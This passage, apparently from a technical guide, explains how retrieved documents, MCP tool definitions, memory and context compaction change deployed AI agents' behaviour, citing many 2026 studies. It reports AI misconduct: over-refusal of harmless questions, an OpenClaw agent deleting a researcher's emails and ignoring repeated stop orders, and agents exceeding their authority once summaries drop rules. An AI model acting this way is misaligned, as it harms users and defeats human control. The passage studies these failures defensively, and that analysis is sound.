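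The earlier study may have found the effect so widely because it used different models and defined a safe document differently. The judges in An and colleagues' earlier study looked for unsafe content, while the later study checked whether the documents answered the question. A safety classifier can pass an encyclopedia article that contains the missing detail, so some of the earlier study's "safe" documents may have belonged in the answer-present group.

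Harmful text in retrieved documents can also make a model too cautious. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, and most of the sets included harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals rose with the number of harmful passages and were most frequent in chemistry. An ordinary collection would contain far less harmful text, so these rates don't predict how often a deployed system would refuse. But a chemical supplier's assistant could still refuse questions about storage if the company's safety sheets describe poisonings.

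A model's safety without documents only partly predicts its safety with them. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. In the newer study that held for Phi, which was safest in both settings. But Qwen was third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the answer or shared the topic. A deployer who ranked candidates on a benchmark of questions without documents could have picked Qwen over two models that were safer with such documents. The newer study tested models with no safety instructions in the prompt and no filters around them. A production system would usually have both, and the deployer would need to test these safeguards with its own documents in place.

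### What the model receives about a tool

Retrieval is often a tool itself, one that only reads. Many harnesses connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard under which a program called a server publishes a list of tools. The relevant page of the standard, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out what a tool definition contains. It includes a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters the tool accepts and their types. The shop's refund tool might look like this:

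| Part | Example | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | issue_refund | Yes |
| Description | Refunds an order to the original payment method | Yes |
| Parameters | Order number (text), amount (number), notify customer (yes or no, optional) | Yes, with a description of each |
| Default | Notifies the customer if the model leaves that setting out | Only if the definition mentions it |
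| Code | Sends the refund to the payment company | No |
| Credential | A key that permits refunds but not withdrawals | No |

The model uses the short text describing each tool, along with the rest of the context, to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. A small edit to that text can therefore change what the system does, even if the tool's code stays the same. Stored memory can also skew the parameter values.

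*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for train tickets. Its departure parameter accepted either a city or a station code. An agent planning a trip from Beijing to Shanghai entered the cities, got all the trains and earned a perfect score. An updated description then mentioned that another tool could look up the station code. The agent now looked up codes first and searched for trains between just two stations. Its calls were still valid, but it scored 5 out of 10.

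### What permissions can and cannot limit

Permissions limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. The harness can restrict which tools it offers the model, and under the Model Context Protocol a server may tailor its list of tools to the caller's credentials. An assistant for the shop's customers might get the order lookup and the refund tool, while the one for warehouse staff gets a tool for checking stock levels. Each tool also uses a credential that has its own limits. If the order lookup uses a read-only database account, no prompt or retrieved page can make it delete an order.

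The credential often permits more than the task requires. The key for the payment system may have to cover every customer's refunds, so the refund tool itself has to check that the order belongs to the person in the conversation. The standard gives similar advice about identifiers that pass between the model and a server. Knowing an identifier should not be enough to use it, and the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

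Permissions also depend on the software that enforces them. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent the same call to two versions of DBHub, a database tool, in read-only mode. The newer version rejected the call in all five runs, while the older one changed the database each time.

A tool turns the model's mistakes into actions, within the limits of its permissions. Suppose the model drops a decimal point and $64.00 becomes 6400. An assistant without tools would promise the customer $6,400, which would be embarrassing and possibly expensive, but staff would have a chance to correct the mistake before any money moved. With a refund tool, the model enters 6400 as the amount and the harness sends it to the payment company. The schema doesn't catch the error because 6400 is a valid number.

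The shop's $100 check would stop that refund, but not a $64 refund on the wrong order, which has a valid amount and format. The standard requires servers to validate inputs, but only recommends that applications let a person refuse a call and show the inputs before a sensitive one. Whether anyone sees the order number before the money goes out therefore depends on how the deployer built the harness.

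### When the default changes between the call and the act

An action can go wrong even if the model makes no mistake. Kim and Kang's clearest example is a tool that creates a GitHub repository for a software project's code. If a call to the tool omits the optional privacy setting, version 1.4 creates a private repository, but version 1.3 creates a public one.

A model that has received the definition from version 1.4 can correctly leave the setting out. If the operator is partway through an update, or has rolled back after a fault, the call may reach a machine running version 1.3, and the repository will then be public. Both versions accept the call as valid, and the call doesn't indicate which version's definition the model had in its context.

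Human approval doesn't necessarily help. Kim and Kang had one of OpenAI's models, gpt-5.6-sol, call an invented tool, and held each call for permission while an update changed the tool's default. All 12 calls then ran with the new effect. Anyone who had approved a call based on the old description would have approved a different action from the one that ran.

The GitHub problem was easy to fix, because both versions created a private repository when the call explicitly specified one. A deployer can apply this fix more widely by making every consequential parameter mandatory, so that the call specifies what should happen. Mandatory parameters give little protection against changes elsewhere in the tool's code.

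### Tools that change after a deployer has checked them

Most of the shop's tools will come from other companies, which can alter them at any time. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the behaviour of real tools changes. They installed 16 publicly available MCP servers at fixed versions and sent test inputs, called probes, to 59 read-only tools. They recorded the responses and later sent the same inputs again. For each tool, they calculated the distance between the new and original responses, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete disagreement). Some tools' responses vary from call to call anyway, so they counted a tool as having drifted only if this distance exceeded the tool's own initial variation.

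Within 24 hours, 4 of the 59 tools had drifted. Three of these were weather tools, whose readings are supposed to change. The fourth recommended documentation pages for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Its distance was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, though its recorded version never changed. The researchers trace this drift to the online service that the tool consults, but they don't know the cause.

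Three more tools began to word their error messages differently when the team had to reinstall some of the servers. The team used the same version numbers, a practice called pinning that developers rely on to keep software constant. But the servers depended on a shared library that they pinned less tightly, so the installer could pick a different release.

In total, 7 of 59 changed over eleven weeks, and nothing suggests that any of the changes was malicious. This isn't a failure rate, because three of the seven were working as intended, three changed only in their error messages, and the servers were not a random sample. Nor were the other 52 all shown to be stable, because ten of the tools answered every probe with an error from the beginning. The study shows that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. The shop could have an accurate list of its software versions and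 still not know that one of its tools had started giving different answers.

Chen and colleagues contrast their census with a much larger study of published descriptions. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. In a typical 30-day period, 11.9% of the servers changed their registry record, and 3.3% changed the description. Three quarters of the records never changed, and the 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes.

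Because the same servers keep changing, extrapolating from the daily rate overstates the share that change over a month. On a typical day about 1.5% of records changed. If each change hit a server at random, the share altered within 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or about 36%, three times the true figure. When Bharti simulated rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes, this caught about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed, and no new arrivals. Bharti recommends comparing a hash, a short code computed from the text, and rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole registry as well.

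The descriptions in this study are server blurbs of at most 100 characters, not the individual tool descriptions that enter a model's context. Bharti did not observe those tool descriptions or the tools' behaviour. The AWS tool could have drifted from 0 to 1 without any change to the wording of its registry entry.

Liu and colleagues measured something closer to what the model receives. They examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had changed or disappeared by the latest. To test whether such changes affect performance, they built 201 tasks around 123 servers and had a model make five rounds of realistic edits to the servers' code. GPT-5.4's average task score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, a drop of 13.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's score started at almost the same level and fell only 5%.

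Adding a tool lowered the models' scores by about a point on average, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.8, while removing a tool or a parameter made little difference. Most of the extra errors were in planning and in interpreting results, which a format check would not catch. Badly formed calls did not become much more common.

This is limited evidence that updates do harm, because the researchers wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that the original tools could solve. Almost any edit to the tools could therefore make them fit the tasks less well. In a test on real version histories, however, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on older versions than on current ones. The safer conclusion is that an agent's performance depends on the version of its tools, and that a score obtained with one version may not apply to another.

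Wrong results from a tool can also go unnoticed in an agent's finished work. Chen and colleagues ran an agent on 16 tasks after secretly replacing some of its tools with copies that had the same descriptions but returned some wrong values. Of the 1,476 results they could check, 93 were wrong, and these affected 15 of the 16 tasks. The benchmark's success score was still 100%, the same as with the genuine tools. The judge was the same model as the agent, so it was not very demanding, but many automated evaluations work similarly.

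ProbeID, the method they propose, compares a tool's current responses with the ones recorded when the deployer first approved it. If a change affects a share φ of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of m random probes reveals it is

1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ

Using 32 probes would reveal a change that affects 5% of inputs about 81% of the time. In practice, the method has to tolerate small differences, or it would reject tools that are merely noisy. In a further test, the method missed changes to 5% of inputs on 14 of 22 locally run tools, even with all the available probes.

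In the agent experiment, the method reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9. The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One of them did calculations on stored data, but its probes all named data that did not exist, so the genuine tool and the copy returned the same error. Checking each tool took about 500 calls. Because the probes actually run the tool, Chen and colleagues restrict them to read-only tools and test copies that can be reset. The shop could check its order lookup this way every night, but it would need a test version of the payment system to check the refund tool.

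## Memory and the shortening of context

Memory changes through ordinary use, whereas a prompt, a manual or a tool changes because somebody alters it, who may work for another company. The harness saves something from one conversation and inserts it into a later one, or it replaces a long conversation with a short summary so that work can continue. Either way, the model's next input contains text that nobody at the deployer wrote and probably nobody there has read.

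### How a note enters memory and comes back

During or after a conversation, a model extracts statements that may be useful later, such as a preference or a past purchase, and the harness stores them. When a new request arrives, the harness adds stored statements to the context, often inside the system prompt. Some products insert everything they hold about a user, while others insert only the statements closest in meaning to the request.

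Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, write the resulting input as

x = [ S ‖ M ‖ T ‖ q ]

A system may act differently on the same user request if its memories change, even when the system prompt and the tool's definition stay the same.

Suppose a customer of the kitchen shop complains about getting four emails over one delivery of saucepans. The harness stores "prefers minimal communication" without the details of the complaint. Two months later she returns a toaster. The refund tool has an optional setting for notifying the customer, and because of that note the model sets it to no. The refund is correct, but she gets no confirmation, even though nobody at the shop decided to stop sending them to her. She writes in to ask where her money is.

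### Personal preferences in professional tool calls

Dabas and colleagues built a test of 105 scenarios to see how far this can go. Each pairs a professional task, in a field such as healthcare, finance or law, with five or six memories from the user's private life. The memories express one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. In one, the user skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The tool can check the data quickly or comprehensively, and the user's reading habits are not a reason to choose the quick check.

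The researchers ran each scenario five times with no memories, with neutral memories and with the biased ones. They counted how many of the tool's critical parameters flipped from their no-memory value to a worse one. If a tool has four critical parameters and two flip, the degradation rate is 0.5. Drift is the difference between the rates with biased and neutral memories:

Δ = r_biased − r_neutral

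All eight models drifted. Their degradation rates were between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones.

Some of this drift came from shared vocabulary. For example, a memory about skimming a book "quickly" shares a word with a setting called "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that no such words matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model whose internals they could examine, the biased memories shifted the internal activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or frugal. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the correct value in 49 of 66 drifted calls.

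Three widely used memory frameworks, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, did not prevent the drift. They often generalized memories when storing them, so that a remark about novels became a standing preference for speed. The stored memory then gave the model no indication that the preference was about novels.

These rates describe a worst case. A model wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to maximize drift in GPT-5.2. Most of the other models drifted even more, so the effect isn't peculiar to the model used for tuning. But the test can't show how often memories spoil tool calls in real use, and Dabas and colleagues warn against using it to estimate that.

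The researchers also ran an automated scan of 6,062 real tools on 288 MCP servers, which flagged 608, or 10%, as having parameters that a personal preference might shift. They then tried to induce drift in GPT-5.2 on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, using the same method of repeated revision. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a code project subject to health privacy rules went from private to public.

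The scan clearly separates more exposed tools from less exposed ones, but a deployer can't assume an unflagged tool is safe. If the two samples are representative, about 510 of the flagged tools and 330 of the unflagged ones would drift under this kind of pressure, so the scan would miss roughly two in five of the tools that drift. The estimate of 330 is very uncertain because it is based on three tools.

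Neither defence tested was sufficient. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased memory in the test, where private life and work never overlap. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. If a setting should never depend on a customer's personality, the shop's engineers can fix its value in code instead of letting the model choose it.

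### How compaction works

Memory carries text between conversations. Compaction shortens a single conversation or task that has grown too long, replacing older context with a summary. It usually goes like this:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the history with a threshold.
2. Once the history reaches the threshold, the harness sends it to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a request to summarise the work so far.
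3. The harness discards the history and builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and sometimes the last few turns.
4. The agent carries on from there. If the context fills up again, the next summary is partly a summary of the previous one.

In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, the harness compacts when

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the most the model can take, and α is the fraction at which the harness acts. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual fraction at 90% to 95%. Some harnesses also clear old tool results or the model's earlier reasoning. The bug that made Claude Code seem forgetful in March was in code of this kind.

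The kitchen shop's customer chats are too short to need compaction, but a back-office agent that works through 400 emails about returns would need it. Suppose the manager starts the agent in the morning and tells it to pay nothing on clearance stock until she has seen a list. After 150 emails, the summary might give the goal, the settled orders and the open ones, but omit her condition. Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries omit such conditions because a model favours the information it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing about a prohibition, even though it may then break it.

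### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. It had sorted a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her next instruction, for her real inbox: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

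The agent began deleting instead. Willison (2026) describes her screenshots, in which she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's own message afterwards referred to hundreds of emails, some of them archived.

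Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on her account alone, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) carefully words its entry as a report. Yue had doubts herself, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

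When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it answered that it did and that it had broken the rule. This answer is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question restated the rule and put it back into the context. But compaction does not explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, which were only minutes old.

Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and a summarising prompt that matched the incident. They ran 100 sessions in which the user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

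The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and deletions followed in 2 of them (8%). It lost the rule in the other 75, and deletions followed in 28 of them (37%). When the researchers repeated the run and had the user restate the rule right after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions still had deletions. A summary can also change the task. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, it turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail, so a one-sentence reminder of the rule would conflict with the task in the summary.

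### What follows when a summary drops a rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect across seven models. Each test session began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work and ended with a request that broke the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call, for instance for a recipient outside the company. Chen defines decay as the rise in violations on the same request:

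Δ = v( M, [ C(H) ; r ] ) − v( M, [ H ; r ] )

Here v is the probability that model M breaks the rule, H is the history, C(H) is the compacted history and r is the final request.

The main run had 1,323 episodes, 189 under each of seven conditions. With the rule in the full history, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to an average of 30%, but it varied widely by model, from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When the models had never received a rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time, since most of the requests were ordinary and only the rule prohibited them.

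Violations depended on whether the rule survived compaction. A judging model examined 405 compacted contexts, including some from runs in which Chen had tampered with the material. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 contexts that kept the rule and 38% in the 315 that lost it. A majority vote of three judges on 81 compaction episodes gave almost the same rates, 0% and 40%.

A rule might survive more often in easy cases, so this split alone doesn't prove that losing the rule causes the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly in tests with GLM-5.1. The model violated the rule 60% of the time when it was removed from the summary and never when it was put back. The model also never broke the rule in a long history without compaction, so length was not the cause, at least at the 5,900 tokens tested.

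Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran a larger version of this test with five models. Their agents did legitimate work, such as restoring a failed service, and always had a permitted way to finish. In four kinds of task, the researchers gave the agents the full history, a summary that kept the limits on their authority, or a summary that omitted those limits. The agents exceeded their authority in 87 of 100 runs when the summary omitted the limits, and in none of the 100 runs in each of the other two conditions.

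Ying and colleagues chose those four tasks because they produced many violations. Across ten kinds of task, the violation rate without the limits was 62%, and for customer refunds, where the agent should have got approval before sending money, it was 48%. The researchers decided what each summary omitted, so these figures show what can happen when a rule is lost but don't measure how often rules are lost. The paper calls the result "loss of control", which is a strong term for an agent taking a sensible step that its summary no longer forbids, as a new employee with the same handover note might well do.

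Agents sometimes broke the rule even when it was in context. In another experiment, on six other kinds of task, Ying and colleagues varied whether the rule was in context and whether agents were able to break it. When the forbidden action was available, agents took it in 9% of runs with the rule in context and 55% without it. Urgent wording in the task raised the rate by only about three percentage points overall.

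### Who writes the summary and where the rule came from

GLM-5.1's clean record in the main run might suggest that it is an unusually obedient model. Chen checked by having one model write the summary and another act on it, using only rules specific to an organisation. Each figure is the share of 15 runs that broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
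| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule about half the time when it worked from another model's summary, so most of its protection had come from its own summaries. Chen concludes that the summary writer drives the failure and the acting model does not. This is slightly too strong, because Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. But the writer still matters more, so a deployer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could make an agent less safe without changing the acting model.

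The kind of rule mattered even more. Five of Chen's nine tasks used local rules, which an organisation makes for itself and which a model could not guess. The other four used norms that providers already train into their models.

| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations after compaction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Local | +67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Local | +62 |
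| Do not send status reports by email | Local | +43 |
| Buy nothing above $100 | Local | +43 |
| Run database commands only in one region | Local | +33 |
| Do not delete production data | Trained | +14 |
| Do not read secret login keys | Trained | +10 |
| Do not reveal a customer's social security number | Trained | 0 |
| Do not switch off security logs | Trained | 0 |

After compaction, violations rose by 50 points on average for the local rules and by 6 for the trained norms. Compaction removes text from the context but does not change the weights, so a model whose summary omits the ban on revealing social security numbers will usually still refuse to reveal them. The weights contain nothing about one company's $100 limit, and the agents broke that limit in nine of 21 runs after compaction. A deployer who tested a compacted agent only with obviously dangerous requests would see almost no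 problem.

A rule's position in the context also determines whether it is compacted. Chen gave three models the same local rules through different channels. After compaction, violations rose by 50 points when the rule came in a user's message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it arrived in a tool's output. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness leaves that message out of compaction. This protection comes from the harness, not the model, so it would disappear in a harness that summarised the system message too.

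In the kitchen shop's system, compaction would leave the $100 refund limit in the system prompt intact, but it could remove the manager's morning instruction about clearance stock and a paragraph of the returns manual that the agent had looked up. Whether memory survives depends on the design. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, but Yue had typed her instruction into the chat. In Chen's test, the harness compacted the memory entry along with the rest of the history.

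Rules are also more likely to be lost when summaries are shorter or the history is summarized repeatedly. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. In a test of repeated compaction, violations reached 78% after four rounds. Chen deliberately set the harness to compact aggressively and used histories much shorter than those of a real day-long task, so the 30% figure shouldn't be read as a rate for deployed agents.

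### Stronger models on longer tasks

Salle and colleagues provide more realistic evidence. They ran four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that can take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. In the program-building task, the agent could not copy the original or use the internet, and it had to write its own implementation. These three rules against cheating appeared once, in the first user message.

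On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Averaged over all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have nothing to restore it from, so losses accumulate. The rise may also partly reflect which runs lasted longest, because few reached thirty compactions and those may have been the ones that lost the most rules.

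Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no clear difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With early compaction, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of the three benchmarks. The agents could reread their files to find out what they had built, but the rules existed only in the context, so an agent could lose them and still score well.

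The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not explain it. The cheating might instead have contributed to the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it. Unlike the inbox and *Governance Decay* experiments, this study shows that rules disappeared but not that harm followed.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions along the way. The next summary kept 81% of 269 constraints. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

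That is much better than the result of Wang and colleagues' wider tests, in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues usually placed a single constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, much of it stitched together from separate conversations on similar topics. Their average also includes crude methods that kept nothing. In the real sessions, many of the constraints described the product itself, so summaries were likely to mention them. A loss rate of about one in three per summary seems a more sensible starting point than either average for an instruction like a manager's "don't touch the clearance stock", though this rate also comes from a small sample of programmers.

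### Putting the rules back

The obvious fix is to keep rules out of the material that the harness compacts. Chen's version, called constraint pinning, stores them in a separate buffer, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains them. The rules took up about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. Pinning didn't make agents refuse permitted work. They completed 99% of allowed actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it appeared only in the full history.

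Pinning works only if the harness can identify which sentences are rules. This is easy when an operator supplies a policy document and harder when a manager mentions a condition halfway through a message about something else. Wang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each user message as it arrives and copies any constraint to a list. The model captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. With the list attached to the summary, the acting model chose the compliant answer on 93% to 96% of two-option questions, up from about 54%.

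Neither method can preserve a condition that nobody put into words, because there is no sentence to copy. Rules also expire. If the manager approves the clearance list at noon, the harness has to remove her earlier instruction, or the agent will keep refusing those refunds. Somebody also needs the authority to remove it. Chen found that a recent message posing as an operator update could still override a pinned rule, since the model cannot reliably tell a real update from a false one when both are text in its context. Chen proposes sending operator updates through a separate channel that conversation text cannot imitate.

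A model may still fail to follow a pinned rule, as in the 13 inbox sessions where the user had just repeated the rule. A separate safeguard is to withhold the tools the model would need to break it. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so at that stage the agent needed tools to list and read her emails but not to delete them. Without a delete tool, it could not have deleted her emails even if it had lost her instruction.

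## How much the surrounding system changes a fixed model's behaviour

Prompts, documents, tools and memory can each change what a model does, but deployers rarely change them one at a time. Moving an assistant to another vendor's harness can change the prompt, the tool descriptions, the handling of old text and the number of model calls at once. To measure the combined effect, researchers run the same models on the same tasks inside several harnesses. Their results seem to conflict. In one large experiment the harness explained 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, while in a smaller one it explained a third.

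### Six models in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored responses from six models, using the versions available in February 2026. The questions came from four existing benchmarks. One tests for social bias and one for popular misconceptions. Another tests for sycophancy, which means giving the answer that suits the user's stated views. The last checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that resemble them. The models answered in four set-ups:

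- direct, with one call containing a standard system prompt and the question;
- a ReAct loop, in which the model can reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds;
- a critic, in which a second call to the same model reviews the draft for unsafe, biased or false content, and the model may then revise it once;
- map-reduce, in which one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a last call combines their answers.

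Across all the benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% for the ReAct loop, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Before collecting any data, Gringras had decided to treat results within 2 points of each other as equivalent. The loop and the critic met that standard. Map-reduce's rate was 7.3 points lower than the direct rate, or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

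The loop's result is weak evidence about agents with real tools. The loop had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself, and the model called none of them in about three quarters of the logged runs. Those runs were close to direct prompting with a longer system prompt.

The critic's average effect is small because larger effects on individual benchmarks cancel out. It raised scores on the misconceptions benchmark by 4.1 points. On bias questions whose passages contained the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. When Gringras tested the loop, the critic and map-reduce on each benchmark separately, only four of the twelve comparisons with direct prompting met the 2-point standard.

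The averages also hide differences between models. The last three columns give the change from direct prompting in percentage points:

| Model | Direct | ReAct loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
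| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

### Why splitting the question lowered the scores

Much of the 7.3-point loss comes from the format of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. A bias question might describe two people and ask which is bad with computers, with "not enough information" among the options. If a worker receives only the sub-question "which of them is more likely to struggle with a computer?", it may guess. The last call receives the original options, but it has to choose among them using answers from workers that didn't receive them.

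Gringras logged the text going into a sample of map-reduce calls. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. A follow-up test with 200 questions and five models included a version of map-reduce in which every worker received the options. The models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when prompted directly, 681 under ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The restored version also told workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

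A small comparison supports the same explanation. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has its own map-reduce arrangement, in which the workers also receive the original question. On 50 bias questions, this arrangement lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28.

Removing the answer options isn't harmful in itself. In another experiment, models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias questions and by 19.6 points on sycophancy questions. Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, because software scored the multiple-choice answers and a judging model scored the open-ended ones. Map-reduce probably did harm because the workers answered one kind of question and the last call had to answer another.

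Customers don't send multiple-choice questions, so a deployer shouldn't expect a 7.3-point loss from map-reduce. But a harness that splits requests can drop other information. If the kitchen shop's assistant split a complaint into "was the kettle damaged?" and "what did it cost?", the sentence saying that the customer has already had a replacement might not reach any worker.

### Opposite effects from the same harness

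On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's share of independent answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The way each model split the questions may explain part of this. The benchmark introduces a user with stated opinions, and the splitting step sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this on 50.4% of the questions and gave an independent answer to 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 did it on 25.8%, and the corresponding rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. When the sub-questions left the opinions out, the workers may have given the last call a more neutral starting point. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and models may be copying opinions on the questions that already invite agreement. The pattern resembles Chen's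 finding on compaction, in which the model that wrote the summary had a large effect on whether the acting model broke a rule.

The wording of a harness's internal prompts also matters. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. The strictest instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy on bias questions in all six models compared with the mildest instructions, by 1.0 point for Opus and 22.6 for Mistral. Most of the lost accuracy was on questions whose passages gave the answer, because the models became too ready to reply that it could not be determined. On the misconceptions benchmark, the strictest instruction to look for misconceptions raised scores in all six models, by up to 12 points over the mildest one. A deployer who reads that "a reviewer step" helped or hurt therefore needs to know what the reviewer's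 prompt said.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested their claim that behaviour depends on the model and its surroundings together by varying the system prompt alone. Three models each handled 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. Two coders, who did not know which prompt was in use, scored how well each response helped the user check the answer, for example by stating assumptions or uncertainties. The scale ran from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the requests that left out important details, with 12 transcripts per cell:

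| Model | Plain prompt | Ask for details first | Propose a plan first | Help the user verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The prompt about verification brought Claude to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Vishwarupe and colleagues call GPT-4o "saturated", which is misleading because 0.33 is near the bottom of the scale and leaves plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o is also an old model. Llama scored highest with no special instructions, but its differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The test covers help with checking an answer, not how often a model breaks a rule, so it supports the general point about interaction better than it supports any estimate of risk.

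### Five harnesses in a simulated bank

Most of these tests score what a model writes. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, scored what agents did. The agents served customers of an invented retail bank, with 13 tools that changed something, such as refunding a fee or executing a transfer, and a manual of forty sections that paraphrased EU rules on credit, payments and data protection. Huyut, who works for a bank, chose four open-weight models that a bank could run on its own machines and switched off their extended reasoning. Each model worked in five harnesses:

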